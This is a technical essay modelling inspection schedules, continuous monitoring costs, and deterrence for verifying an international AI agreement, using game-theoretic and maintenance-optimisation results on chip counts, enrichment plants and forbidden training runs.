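In an inspection game, the inspector looks for the best schedule against an operator that picks the worst possible moment. An early result came from Derman, who in 1961 studied machines that can break down without anyone noticing. He looked for the inspection times that minimize the worst-case expected cost when the probability of a breakdown at any given time is unknown. In his model, each inspection costs money and detects an existing failure only with a fixed probability, and the best schedule is a fixed timetable.

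Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, replaced the machine with an opponent that cannot see the inspections, and allowed random inspection dates. In the simplest version, an inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, and there is one extra visit before then. If the opponent knows that the visit is on 1 July, it can violate for half a year, either from 1 January until the visit or from 2 July until the end of December.

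Diamond's inspectorate draws the date at random instead. An operator that waits a day to start its violation loses that day, because waiting does not delay discovery. But if the visit happens to fall on that day, the operator avoids it and can continue until the end of the year. The inspectorate can balance this loss and gain by giving each day a probability of one divided by the number of days left in the year. These probabilities add up to one at around day 231, so the visit never comes after that day. The average delay falls from half a year to 365/2.718, or about 134 days.

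With more visits, Diamond's solution gives each visit its own part of the year and uses one random draw to set all the dates. With two visits, for example, a draw in the middle of the range puts them on about day 79 and day 236 (calculated). An operator that saw the first visit could work out the date of the second, so the method works only if the operator can't see the visits.

Operators can see on-site inspectors arrive. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) models an operator that sees each visit and then decides whether to start a violation. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), a monograph on models of this kind, shows that if visits are perfect, the inspectorate's best dates are evenly spaced and can even be announced in advance. Random dates with the same averages would do equally well. The table gives the average delay for both cases, assuming perfect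 visits and a thorough inspection at the end of the year.

| Visits before the year-end inspection | Operator can't see visits | Operator sees visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 days | 183 days |
| 2 | 78 days | 122 days |
| 3 | 55 days | 91 days |
| 12 | 15 days | 28 days |

For k invisible visits, the delay is close to 1/(2k + 2/3) of a year, and for k visible ones it is 1/(k + 1). Invisibility nearly halves the delay when there are many visits. Avenhaus and Krieger mention instruments and remote surveillance as inspections that an operator might not be able to observe. An inspectorate that checks a seal or a camera remotely at unannounced times can probably get the shorter delays, but one that sends people cannot.

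A false alarm can reveal a check that the operator would not otherwise notice. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) analyzes a single check of this kind. After a false alarm, the operator knows that the check is over and starts the violation immediately. This adds little to the average detection delay, and false alarms matter far more because of the visits they cause. If the check misses 10% of violations, the average delay is 148 days with no false alarms, 150 days with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 154 days with a 20% chance (calculated from the paper's formula).

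If visits are visible but can miss a violation, the average detection delay is 1/(1 + kp) of a year, where k is the number of visits a year and p is the probability that each finds the violation. Avenhaus and Krieger apply this to a nuclear site where the delay should average 2.9 months. Four visits are enough if each has a 78% chance of finding the violation, and so are seven visits with a 45% chance. An inspectorate can therefore make a few careful visits or many quick ones, and which is cheaper depends on how much of the cost per visit, c, is travel.

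#### Detection before a deadline

The results so far count every day of delay equally. Avenhaus and Krieger also cover games in which detection counts only if it happens within a critical time. They trace the idea to the IAEA's conversion times, which estimate how long it takes to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. These range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium.

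In such a game, unpredictability helps even if the operator sees every visit, and a fixed number of visits can be a weakness. Suppose the forbidden activity takes one calendar month, only a visit in that month can find it, and inspectors come in three randomly chosen months each year. An operator that commits to a month in advance runs a 25% risk of a visit. But an operator that counts visits can wait until December. In three years out of four, the inspectors have already used all their visits, and it can act without risk. In the remaining years, it knows that a visit is coming and does nothing.

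The inspectorate can prevent this by deciding separately each month whether to visit, with a 25% chance each time. The risk is then the same every month, whatever happened before. But the budget becomes less predictable, since about one year in six would have five or more visits and about one in thirty would have none. *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) compares the two arrangements and concludes that a fixed number of visits has no deterrent effect, whereas a fixed average may take more effort. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector that commits to a random schedule can deter the other side from cheating while visits remain, but not after the last one.

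A visit on one random day of each month has the same weakness. If inspectors come on the 3rd, the operator knows they won't return before the next month.

Random dates are also awkward in practice. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that a site might not admit inspectors at 2:17 on a Sunday morning, and they suggest moving such a visit to the nearest workable time. This is harmless if violations last for weeks, but if they last for hours, an operator can commit them on weekends without risking an inspection.

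#### When predictable visits are better

All these models assume that the inspectorate carries out the schedule it has chosen. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a regulated party makes an effort to comply but sometimes lapses anyway. It knows when it has lapsed and can report the lapse. An inspector can check only through costly visits, and can impose fines.

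In the best arrangement they find, a party that reports compliance pays nothing, but inspectors visit it at regular, predictable intervals. A party that reports a lapse pays a continuing fine, and inspectors stay away until it reports that it is complying again. It also pays a one-time fine for the lapse, which is lower if it reports early, so it has no reason to stay silent and hope to fix the problem before the next visit.

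The visits are predictable because fixed dates keep the inspector from skipping them. If everyone reports honestly, the inspector already knows what each visit will find and is tempted to save the money, and with random dates nobody could tell whether a visit had been skipped or the draw hadn't called for one. With fixed dates, the other party notices a missed visit and stops making an effort, which leaves the inspector worse off than paying for the visit.

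If the inspector could commit to a random schedule, random visits would be cheaper. Achim and Knoepfle suggest ways to do this, such as having one body plan the visits and another carry them out, and keeping records that anyone can check. An AI inspectorate could do both, and would need to, since member states that trust each other's reports would probably be the first to question paying for visits.

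The result depends on lapses lasting. As compliance becomes less persistent, the inspector can infer less about the past from a lapse, and the cost of predictable visits grows without limit. The result therefore suits lapses such as a miscounted rack or a broken seal, which remain until someone fixes them. It is a poor guide to an operator that intends to hide a short computation, because that operator has no reason to report anything.

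### What recording and transmission add

An unattended recorder helps detect short violations because it extends the trace persistence, e. If it stores its data for 100 days, inspectors who come within 100 days of the end of a violation can still find it, so e rises to 100 days even if the activity itself leaves little trace.

If inspectors also visit at least every 100 days, they collect all the stored data before any is lost. The detection probability then depends on the instrument's availability (the share of time in which it works and its data are trustworthy) and on the chance that reviewers recognize the violation in the record. It no longer depends on how long the violation lasts or whether the operator knows the inspection dates. Four visits a year are enough for the 100 days of storage in the draft standards at Brookhaven. The IAEA's battery-powered neutron detector stores eight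 weeks of readings, so it needs seven visits a year.

The random-visit formula overestimates the chance of detection when a site has a recorder. If the camera was off in May, visits in June and September will both find that the record for May is missing, so the second visit does not raise that chance. An extra visit mostly lets inspectors find a gap sooner, and the money is usually better spent on a second instrument.

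Remote transmission shortens the delay to the time analysts need to review the data. The next table compares the regimes for a seven-day violation that leaves no traces, with four evenly spaced visits a year. It assumes that inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a violation that is ongoing during a visit, that the instruments and reviewers together catch 95% of violations, and that review takes three days.

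| Regime | Operator starts on a random day | Operator starts just after a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Visits alone | 7% detected, within the week | 0% detected |
| Visits and an unattended recorder | 95% detected, after 49 days on average | 95% detected, after 94 days |
| Remote transmission | 95% detected, after 3 days | 95% detected, after 3 days |

Continuous monitoring raises detection probability almost entirely through recording and shortens detection delay almost entirely through transmission, so an inspectorate that wants only proof can record data without transmitting it.

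For a violation that lasts a year, the recorder adds little. Four visits alone are almost certain to find it, after 56 days on average, compared with 49 days with the recorder. Transmission still cuts the delay to three days. Matching that with random visits alone would take about 135 visits a year.

Transmission also raises the detection probability a little, because the inspectorate learns of breakdowns sooner. It protects evidence too, because an operator can't destroy data that have already reached headquarters. If the data were stored only on site, an operator that wanted to hide a violation could stage a fire to destroy the recorder before the next visit, and the inspectors would know that something had happened but not what.

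Transmitting the data may also cost less than collecting it on site. Four collection trips a year cost $200,000 at the assumed price, compared with the $12,000 assumed for data links and storage. The saving is smaller if inspectors would visit anyway, for example to count chips.

### When early warning is worth paying for

Transmission is worth its cost if the time it saves makes the detection delay plus the response time shorter than the time until the harm is done.

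Suppose a forbidden activity takes 30 days and does its harm on the last day, and governments need 20 days to confirm the evidence, agree on what to do and get the site to stop. The inspectorate must then detect the activity within its first ten days. If monitoring data is transmitted and review takes three days, the inspectorate has a week to spare. With monthly visits on dates the operator doesn't know, even perfect inspectors would arrive soon enough in only about a third of cases.

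When detection must be timely, the window for visits shrinks from d + e to the part of the violation in which a response can still succeed, here ten days. Reaching a 90% chance of timely detection with random visits and p = 0.9 takes 93 visits a year, three times the 31 needed to detect the activity at all. Traces don't help because they extend the window only at the end, when a response would come too late. A recorder helps only if inspectors happen to read it in time.

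If governments need 60 days to respond, they will not stop the activity in time, and transmission only lets the argument about penalties start earlier. A recorder would provide the same proof. An inspectorate that pays for a three-day warning should also ask its members how long they would take to act on one, because a slow response can make the faster instrument a waste of money.

Some harm builds up during a violation rather than coming at the end. Rothenstein and Zamir have pollution in mind, where the damage grows for as long as the discharge continues. Each day of earlier detection then reduces the damage, however slow the response, so T/2 and 1/(λp) are the right quantities to compare.

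Proof that arrives after a violation is enough when a response can still undo the harm, or when discovery is certain and the penalty is severe enough to deter the operator from starting. Deterrence also depends on what the operator would gain. An operator that expects to win an election, a war or a market before the proof arrives may accept the penalty.

Some violations of an AI agreement can be reversed after they are detected, and others can't. If someone moves chips out of a data center, the chips still exist when inspectors notice, and a state can be made to return or account for them, so an annual count may be enough. A forbidden training run produces a model that the developer can copy in minutes. Proof that arrives after the run has ended can support a penalty, but the model can't be taken back.

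## When continuous monitoring is cheaper at a single site

The cost of inspection is the required number of visits times the price per visit. The break-even duration, d*, is the violation length below which catching the violation with instruments costs less than catching it with inspections.

### The break-even duration

To reach a detection probability P, an inspectorate needs ln(1/(1 − P))/(p(d + e)) random visits a year, and each visit costs c. If the instruments also reach P, they are cheaper when

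d + e < ln(1/(1 − P)) · c/(p · M)

and d* is the right-hand side minus e. If this is negative, visits are cheaper for violations of any duration.

Prices affect d* only through the ratio M/c, the number of visits a year that the monitoring money would buy. For example, d* is the same for a site where instruments cost $400,000 a year and a visit costs $50,000 as for a remote site where instruments cost $2 million a year and a visit costs $250,000. The values in the table are for p = 0.9 and no traces.

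| Visits a year that M would buy | d* if P = 50% | d* if P = 90% | d* if P = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 days | 233 days | 304 days |
| 8 | 35 days | 117 days | 152 days |
| 12 | 23 days | 78 days | 101 days |
| 52 | 5 days | 18 days | 23 days |

Each trip the instruments cause adds one to M/c. Under the assumed costs, purchase, upkeep, data review and repairs are equivalent to 6.5 visits a year. False alarms add one visit and outages add half a visit, for a total of eight. Trips to collect data from an unattended recorder also add one each, as do visits the inspectorate must make under either regime, such as those to count chips.

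Suppose an agreement requires a 99% chance of detecting a violation, and the instruments provide 95%. In the worked example, where a violation lasts a month and leaves traces for half a month, meeting the requirement with random visits alone would take 46 visits a year and cost $2.3 million. Combining the instruments with 16 visits would cost $1.2 million in total, because the visits only have to catch four-fifths of the violations the instruments miss. The instruments replace 30 visits a year whether the requirement is 96% or 99.9%. These figures assume that visits can find the violations the instruments miss.

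### The lowest total cost

Under the total-cost criterion, nobody sets P in advance. Suppose violations start at a rate of μ a year, each continues until someone finds it, and each does harm worth h dollars per year until then. With λ random visits a year, the average detection delay is 1/(λp), so the yearly cost is

cλ + μh/(λp)

More visits raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is lowest where its derivative, c − μh/(pλ²), is zero. The best visit rate and the lowest cost are then

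λ = √(μh/(pc)) and 2√(μhc/p)

At the inspection rate that minimizes total cost, the inspectorate spends as much on visits as undetected violations cost. Continuous monitoring costs M + μhδ, where δ is the instruments' short detection delay.

Suppose a visit costs $50,000 (c) and has an 80% chance of detecting an ongoing violation (p), while instruments cost $400,000 a year (M) and detect a violation after three days. The chance that a violation starts in a given year is one in ten. If an undetected violation does harm at a rate of $10 million a year, the best schedule is five visits a year, which cost $250,000 and leave $250,000 of expected harm, for a total of $500,000. The instruments are cheaper, at about $408,000 including expected harm. If the harm rate is only $3 million a year, about three visits are best, and their total of $275,000 is less than the cost of the instruments.

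If instruments detect violations with negligible delay, they are cheaper when μh exceeds pM²/(4c), which is $640,000 a year at these prices. At that point the best schedule is four visits a year, half of the eight that M would buy. An inspectorate that already visits at the best rate should consider instruments once they cost less than twice what it spends on visits, because they also remove nearly all the harm done while violations go undetected.

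The best number of visits grows with the square root of the expected harm. If the harm quadruples, the best number of visits and the total cost of relying on them both double, while the cost of the instruments hardly changes. Above about $3.6 billion a year in expected harm, visits become cheaper again, at about 300 a year, because the three-day delay in reviewing instrument data has become too expensive. An inspectorate in that position would do better to pay analysts to review the data faster.

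The $10 million case assumes that instruments catch every violation and that visits are random. If instruments miss 5% of violations, and each missed one lasts a year before something else reveals it, the total cost with instruments rises from $408,000 to about $458,000. If visits are evenly spaced and violations start at times unrelated to them, the average delay before detection is shorter, and the lowest total cost with visits falls from $500,000 to about $387,000, which is less than the cost with instruments. But if the operator starts a violation just after a visit, the total with evenly spaced visits is $500,000 again.

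The formulas are this simple because violations start at a constant rate and the harm grows evenly. The best interval usually has no such formula. *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* explains that finding it takes a numerical search and knowledge of how failures are distributed over time, and gives a quick approximation instead.

The calculation is different for violations that end by themselves, because the harm depends on whether anyone detects them, not how soon. If an undetected violation costs L, the yearly cost is cλ + μL · exp(−λp(d + e)). The first visit is worth making only if μLp(d + e) exceeds c. If μL is $1 million (for example, a one-in-ten chance each year of a $10 million loss), no visit pays for itself when d + e is less than 23 days. In the worked example, d + e is about 46 days and the best schedule is seven random visits a year, for a total yearly cost of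 about $847,000. Instruments that detect 95% of violations reduce that total to $450,000.

### The best use of a fixed budget

A fixed budget B buys B/c visits, where c is the cost of a visit. *Two-stage monitoring design and budgeted condition-based maintenance for LED lighting systems* (2026) models maintenance this way. Each visit has one cost for the trip and another for each zone the technicians measure. The budget therefore caps the number of visits, and a search under that cap finds the best schedule. An inspectorate can split its costs the same way to decide between more trips and more thorough ones.

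With a budget B, random visits detect a violation with probability 1 − exp(−Bp(d + e)/c). The next table compares this with instruments that detect 95% of violations. The budget is $400,000, which buys either the instruments or eight visits. As before, p = 0.8 and traces last half a month.

| Violation duration | Eight random visits | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 32% | 95% |
| 1 month | 55% | 95% |
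| 3 months | 85% | 95% |
| 6 months | 97% | 95% |
| 1 year | 99.9% | 95% |

Visits and instruments do equally well when a violation lasts about 156 days. Visits do better for longer violations because inspectors get several chances to detect them, whereas extra time doesn't help instruments if the violation is in a blind spot.

For $600,000, the inspectorate can pay for either twelve visits, which detect a month-long violation 70% of the time, or the instruments and four visits, which together detect it about 97% of the time.

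The answer changes if the limit is on inspection time. The IAEA's standard ceiling of 50 person-days a year for a reactor would allow eight visits of six person-days, the size assumed in the cost ledger. Instruments use few person-days, so an inspectorate at its ceiling can add them without giving up visits if someone pays for them.

### Models from machine maintenance

Factory managers have a similar choice between sending a technician to check a machine from time to time and fitting sensors that monitor it continuously. Sherwin (1989), in *Inspect or Monitor*, complained that monitoring was becoming more popular despite evidence that inspection at intervals is sometimes the better policy. Sherwin (1990) offered a way to compare their costs, using Markov models simple enough for a programmable calculator. In these models, a machine is always in one of a few states, such as good, defective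 or failed, and moves between them at constant rates. The user finds the cheapest average interval for inspections at random times, then compares the cost of those inspections with the cost of continuous monitoring.

Sherwin's *An inspection model for automatic trips and warning instruments* assumes randomly timed inspections because they simplify the mathematics, whereas in arms control random timing has a different purpose. The model covers warning instruments, which sometimes shut a machine down for no reason and can have hidden faults that only an inspection finds. A sensor that replaces inspections of a machine therefore needs some inspections too.

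A later paper, *Delay-time modelling of a critical system subject to random inspections* by Scarf, Cavalcante and Lopes, models a machine that develops a defect, keeps running for a while and then fails. Replacing the machine before it fails costs 1 unit of money, a failure costs 5 and an inspection costs 0.04. In the main example, the defect appears after about 9 units of time on average (calculated), and the failure comes about 2 units after that. The cheapest periodic schedule has an inspection every 0.725 units of time, for a total cost of 0.229 per unit of time. With random inspections at the same price and frequency, the total cost is 18% higher.

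If sensors revealed every defect immediately, the only other cost would be early replacements, at about 0.110 per unit of time (calculated). The owner could therefore pay up to 0.119 for the sensors and still spend less than under the periodic schedule. That is a little over twice the 0.055 spent on inspections under that schedule, close to the factor of two in the total-cost model above.

The time between defect and failure varies a lot in that example. When Scarf and colleagues reduced this variation, random inspections cost 33% more than periodic ones, and then 57% more. Random timing has no advantage when inspecting a machine, since a machine can't exploit a known schedule.

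Monitoring looks less favorable for bridges. Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub (2022), in *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring*, simulated a two-span bridge over 50 years. In one case, inspectors came every five years at €20,000 a visit, and also after floods or when the estimated risk was high. In the other, vibration sensors replaced the five-yearly visits. The sensors were worth about €111,000 over the bridge's life, before subtracting their own cost. Spread over 50 years at the study's 2% discount rate, this is about €3,500 a year (calculated), which wouldn't pay for much equipment. The study calls the €111,000 an upper limit because it assumes that the sensors never fail and that the owner trusts them completely.

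Almost all of this value comes from skipping inspections. In one simulated history without floods, the saving was €113,000, the discounted cost of the nine skipped inspections (calculated). The sensors were more useful when people did not notice sudden damage. In one such history, the sensors led to a repair in year 36, compared with year 38 for inspections alone.

Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019), in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, compare monitoring with inspections that the owner can schedule freely, which are harder to beat than inspections on a fixed timetable. For a system of three deteriorating components, permanent monitoring was worth 3% of the lifetime cost when each reading was right half the time, and 11% when it was always right. These figures apply when inspectors and instruments are equally accurate. If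 inspectors are more accurate, the value of monitoring can be negative, even if the instruments are free.

Some models combine periodic inspection with continuous monitoring. Sherwin and Al-Najjar (1999), in *Practical models for condition monitoring inspection intervals*, divided the decline of roller bearings in paper mills into three phases: no defect, a possible defect, and final deterioration. Technicians inspect the bearings at intervals during the first two phases, and continuous monitoring starts only in the last. An inspectorate could similarly install temporary cameras after a visit turns up an anomaly. This would suit a slow diversion of chips better than a short computation, which would be over before the cameras were installed.

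Other models separate costs that the simple formulas lump together. *Comparison of sequential and continuous inspection strategies for deteriorating systems* (Lam and Yeh, 1994) accounts for the time an inspection takes, which many earlier models treated as zero. At a data center that has to stop its machines for inspectors, that time is the lost operating time included in c.

Freiesleben and Guérin (2015), in *Homogenization and Clustering as a Non-Statistical Methodology to Assess Multi-Parametrical Chain Problems*, look at production lines, where inspectors discard faulty products after the factory has paid to make them and monitoring prevents the faults. Suppose a line has one stage, a product costs $100 to make and $1 to inspect, and neither method makes mistakes. If 5% of products are faulty, each good one costs $106.32 with inspection, so monitoring is cheaper if it adds less than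 $6.32 per product. If 1% are faulty, the limit is $2.02. Both limits are calculated from the paper's formulas with assumed prices. The fault rate has the same effect here as μ in the total-cost model, so instruments have to be cheap to be worth buying where violations are rare.

De Jonge and Scarf, in *A review on maintenance optimization*, cover more than 200 papers from 2001 to 2018 and find that only a few apply their model to a real case. The models are good evidence about which quantities matter, but weak evidence about whether continuous monitoring or periodic inspection costs less in practice.

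### When the operator chooses the timing

Engineers can estimate the length of a bearing's warning period from past failures because the bearing wears out at the same speed however often technicians inspect it. But an operator that intends to break an agreement chooses d, and can shorten the violation until visits are likely to miss it.

Suppose the inspectorate plans for violations of 116 days and makes eight random visits a year, which catch 90% of them at the assumed p and e. If the operator finishes in a month instead, the same visits catch 55% of violations, and if it finishes in a week, they catch 32%. To restore 90%, the inspectorate would need 23 visits a year for month-long violations and 47 for week-long ones. The 47 visits would cost about $2.4 million, while the instruments would still cost $400,000. The duration to compare with d* is therefore that of the shortest violation that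 would still be worthwhile for the operator. Past violations are a poor guide to this, especially the ones that inspectors caught, since those were probably longer than average.

Splitting a violation into several short pieces doesn't help against random visits, because the pieces add up to the same exposure and each may leave its own traces. To reduce its exposure, the operator has to do the work faster. Finishing 116 days of computing in a month takes almost four times as many chips, which the operator has to get from somewhere. So even visits that would probably miss the shorter violation can make it more expensive.

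The operator can also time a violation to avoid instruments. An operator that can see when a camera is down may wait for an outage long enough to hide the violation. The chance that the violation goes unrecorded can then be higher than the 5% that an availability of 95% suggests. The ledger therefore includes compensating visits, and the inspectorate should keep the condition of its instruments secret if it can.

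#### How much detection deters

In the general game of *Inspection and crime prevention*, someone who breaks the rules keeps the profit if nobody catches them and pays a fine if someone does. Call the gain G and the penalty F. A violation then brings the operator (1 − P)G − PF on average, which is negative when

P > G/(G + F)

An operator that stands to gain $100 million and would lose $900 million if caught is deterred by a detection probability above 10%. If the amounts are reversed, deterrence requires a probability above 90%. The gain and the penalty therefore set the required detection probability, which determines the number of visits and the break-even duration. The table uses the worked example again, and its third column is for a violation that lasts a month.

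| Penalty | Detection probability needed to deter | Random visits a year | d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth of the gain | 90% | 23 | 116 days |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 7 | 24 days |
| Three times the gain | 25% | 3 | 1 day |
| Nine times the gain | 10% | 1 | None: visits are always cheaper |

Larger and more credible penalties therefore favor inspection visits over continuous monitoring. Governments that expect to argue for months about how to punish a violation should probably plan for the upper rows.

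The condition assumes that an operator loses its gain if caught. If it keeps the gain, as a developer might after copying a forbidden model, a violation brings G − PF on average and deterrence requires P > G/F. A penalty equal to the gain then deters only if detection is certain. A smaller penalty doesn't deter at any detection probability, so detection has to come early enough to stop the violation.

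The total-cost model treats μ as fixed, but if violations respond to monitoring, μ should fall sharply once P passes the deterrence threshold. The inspectorate then needs only the cheapest way to pass the threshold, so the required-probability criterion applies, with G/(G + F) as the required probability. G is difficult to estimate. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on the other side's gain, so an inspector can distribute a given number of visits well without knowing G, but it needs G to work out how many visits are enough.

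Penalties work differently if inspectors decide each time whether an inspection is worth the cost. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) restates the well-known result that, in equilibrium, each side's behavior depends only on the other side's payoffs. The share of people who break the rules equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a violation, so heavier penalties reduce inspections but not violations. If an inspection costs $50,000 and catching a violation is worth $500,000 to the inspector, one in ten people will break the rules.

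Instruments help here because one more check of data that have already arrived costs very little, so the inspector has little reason to skip it. According to the paper, real people probably do not randomize as precisely as the equilibrium requires. It also models populations that adapt over time.

### The example with one input changed at a time

In the worked example, with random visits and a required detection probability of 90%, d* is 116 days. The table varies one assumed input at a time and holds the others fixed.

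| Input | Changed to | M/c | d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.0 | 116 days |
| Per-visit detection probability, 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 195 days |
| | 0.95 | 8.0 | 95 days |
| Trace persistence, half a month | none | 8.0 | 131 days |
| | 100 days | 8.0 | 31 days |
| Service life, 7 years | 5 years | 9.2 | 99 days |
| | 10 years | 7.1 | 132 days |
| False alarms that lead to a visit, 1 a year | 0 | 7.0 | 135 days |
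| | 4 a year | 11.0 | 80 days |
| | 12 a year | 19.0 | 40 days |

Despite the argument over it at Brookhaven, the service life has a limited effect on d* because the purchase cost is less than half of M. Halving the life from ten years to five lowers d* by only a quarter. An inspectorate that is unsure how long its cameras will last can usually still tell which regime is cheaper.

Trace persistence matters most, because each extra day reduces d* by one day. If traces last longer than 131 days, visits are cheaper however long the violation lasts. Before buying instruments, the inspectorate should therefore find out what traces a violation leaves and how long they last. Making evidence last longer may also be the cheapest improvement, for example by requiring the operator to keep logs it can't alter.

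A lower p raises d*. If visits all fail for the same reason, for example because the operator pauses whenever inspectors arrive, the formula underestimates the advantage of instruments.

The 116-day figure applies only to random visits. Eight evenly spaced visits reach 90% detection for violations as short as 59 days if the operator doesn't know the dates, and as short as 76 days if the operator knows them but can't pause the activity or remove the traces. An inspectorate that can keep a regular schedule secret therefore has less need for instruments.

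For a violation that lasts a month, the instruments are cheaper in every row of the table. With traces that last 100 days, they save only about $3,000 a year, far less than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. But with both 100-day traces and four false alarms a year, visits are cheaper for violations of any duration.

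## Site size, several sites and a fixed budget

The break-even duration depends on prices only through the ratio M/c, and both M and c change with site size. Site size also affects how quickly an operator can finish a forbidden activity. An inspectorate with many sites must decide how to divide its money among them.

### How the cost of a visit grows with the site

Inspectors at a large site rarely check everything. They draw a random sample from the operator's declared list and see whether those items are where they should be. Suppose the list has N items, m of them are missing, and the inspectorate accepts a probability β of overlooking all of them. If inspectors check a share x of the list, each missing item stays out of the sample with probability 1 − x, so all m stay out with probability of about (1 − x)^m. Setting this equal to β gives the number of items to check:

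N(1 − β^(1/m))

The table shows the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (β = 0.05).

| Chips on the declared list | Sample if 1% are missing | Sample if 16 are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 259 | 171 |
| 10,000 | 295 | 1,708 |
| 100,000 | 299 | 17,075 |

If the forbidden quantity is a share of the site, the sample hardly grows with the site. It levels off at about three divided by the share, or 300 for a share of 1%. If the forbidden quantity is an absolute number, the sample grows in proportion to the site. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues uses an absolute number, since it would let nobody keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

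Assuming two minutes per chip, 299 checks take ten hours, which fits easily within the six staff-days on site in the visit priced earlier. The 17,075 checks take 71 staff-days and raise the cost of the visit from $50,000 to about $115,000, before any extra cost for the site's escorts.

Seals make the larger job manageable. Suppose the 100,000 chips sit in 1,000 sealed racks. All 16 missing chips could come from one rack, so m is 1 and inspectors have to check 950 of the seals. At two minutes per seal, that takes four staff-days. Inspectors still have to open some racks at the start to confirm what is in them.

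Uranium enrichment plants are a real example of an absolute limit. They raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs, in material that arrives and leaves in steel cylinders. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, calculated how many cylinders inspectors would have to measure each year at three model plants. The goal was a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity, or 20% in a state where the IAEA has concluded that nothing is hidden.

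| Plant capacity (smallest = 1) | Cylinders a year (calculated sum) | Measurements for 50% | Measurements for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 274 | 72 | 27 |
| 6 | 1,644 | 429 | 153 |
| 18 | 4,932 | 1,284 | 457 |

A significant quantity takes two cylinders of feed or product, or three of depleted waste (calculated from the plants' flows). With m set to 2 or 3, the sampling formula reproduces five of the six totals in the table exactly, and gives 1,281 instead of 1,284 for the other. The significant quantity is the same at every plant, so inspectors must measure about a quarter of the cylinders at each plant to reach a 50% detection probability, and the largest plant needs 18 times as much work as the smallest.

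Accounting for the material doesn't solve this problem. When an operator adds up everything that enters and leaves, the typical error is about 0.2% of the flow. That is 0.18 of a significant quantity at the smallest plant but 3.2 significant quantities at the largest, enough to hide a diversion. Similarly, a meter that measured the activity of a 100,000-chip data center to within 1% could not show what 16 chips, or even 500, were doing.

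### How the cost of instruments grows with the site

Some instrument costs, such as the data link, the software and part of the analysts' time, are the same at any site. The rest depend on how many places need an instrument. Suppose the $400,000 a year in the worked example consists of $200,000 in fixed costs and $10,000 for each of 20 instruments, and that the site has 10,000 chips. At a site ten times as large, the total depends on what the instruments monitor.

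If the number of entrances is proportional to the length of the outer wall, it grows only with the square root of the floor area, so the larger site needs about 63 instruments and M is about $830,000. The number of racks grows in proportion to the number of chips, so instrumenting the racks takes 200 instruments and M is $2.2 million. The number of network links to cover can grow slowly or quickly, depending on which links the inspectorate has to watch. Only a few leave the building, but the number of links between servers grows at least as fast as the number of servers.

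The next table combines these costs with the costs of visits at the larger site. At the smaller site, M/c is about 8 in every case.

| Instruments watch | Visits look for | M | c | M/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrances | 1% of the chips | $830,000 | $50,000 | 17 |
| Entrances | 16 chips | $830,000 | $115,000 | 7 |
| Racks | 1% of the chips | $2.2 million | $50,000 | 44 |
| Racks | 16 chips | $2.2 million | $115,000 | 19 |

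On price alone, a larger site therefore favors visits in three of the four cases. The exception is where inspectors search for a few chips and instruments only have to monitor the doors. At a large site, instruments on racks cost less than visits only if the visits would have to be very frequent.

Visits may have to be more frequent at a larger site, because it can finish a fixed amount of forbidden work sooner. With ten times as many chips, a training run of a given size takes about a tenth of the time, if the work divides well among them. If a violation leaves no traces, catching it then takes ten times as many random visits, so the number of visits grows in proportion to the number of racks. Boyer and colleagues found this effect at enrichment plants. They concluded that unannounced visits can detect the production of bomb-grade uranium only if the operator needs 20 to 30 days to make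 one significant quantity. That is likely only at small plants, so they recommended unattended instruments for large ones.

### Sharing costs among sites

An inspectorate with several sites can spread some costs across them. In the ledger for a single visit, travel days, fares and lodging come to $9,000. If one trip covers two neighboring sites, the second visit costs at least 18% less, and up to 38% less if the inspectors also use the same equipment at both. A regional office saves much of the same travel money, so the two savings overlap. Monitoring with instruments also costs less per site when there are several, because one group of analysts and one stock of spare parts can serve many sites.

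Shared trips are easier to predict, however, because once inspectors arrive at one site, an operator with another site nearby can guess where they will go next. Visiting the second site on only some trips, chosen at random, makes the visits harder to predict while keeping part of the saving.

If there are many more sites than visits, inspectors can choose sites at random. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does this for ordinary chemical plants that could make weapon ingredients. *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sengupta and Hassan, 2018) reports that the organisation inspected 521 of more than 4,560 such sites between April 2000 and December 2007 and found no violations. Toward the end of that period, the organisation made about 100 such inspections a year, so the average site had about a 2% chance of a visit each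 year.

Under the single-site deterrence condition, a 2% chance of detection deters an operator only if the penalty is at least about 45 times the gain from a violation, even if every inspection would find any violation. Random selection spreads a small budget fairly across sites, but it can't replace a larger budget where the gain from a violation is high.

The convention also limits each site to two inspections a year. A state may receive no more than three plus 5% of its number of sites, up to a maximum of 20. Within those limits, Sengupta and Hassan looked for the selection rule that would find a violation in as many countries as possible. A country's chance of selection should grow roughly with the square root of its number of sites, so a country with 400 sites should get about twice as many inspections as one with 100. The chance should stop growing at 340 sites, where a state reaches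 the limit of 20.

The choice of selection rule made little difference. The best rule found violations in 4% to 10% more countries than the worst one the organization had used or considered (calculated). The number of inspections matters far more than the selection rule, which negotiators had argued about for most of a decade.

### Spreading or concentrating the effort

Whether an inspectorate should cover every site a little or a few sites well depends on how the chance of detection grows with effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) models one inspector and two inspected parties. The inspector should divide its effort between the two if each added unit raises the chance of detection by less than the one before, and should put all of it into one party chosen at random if each unit raises the chance by more.

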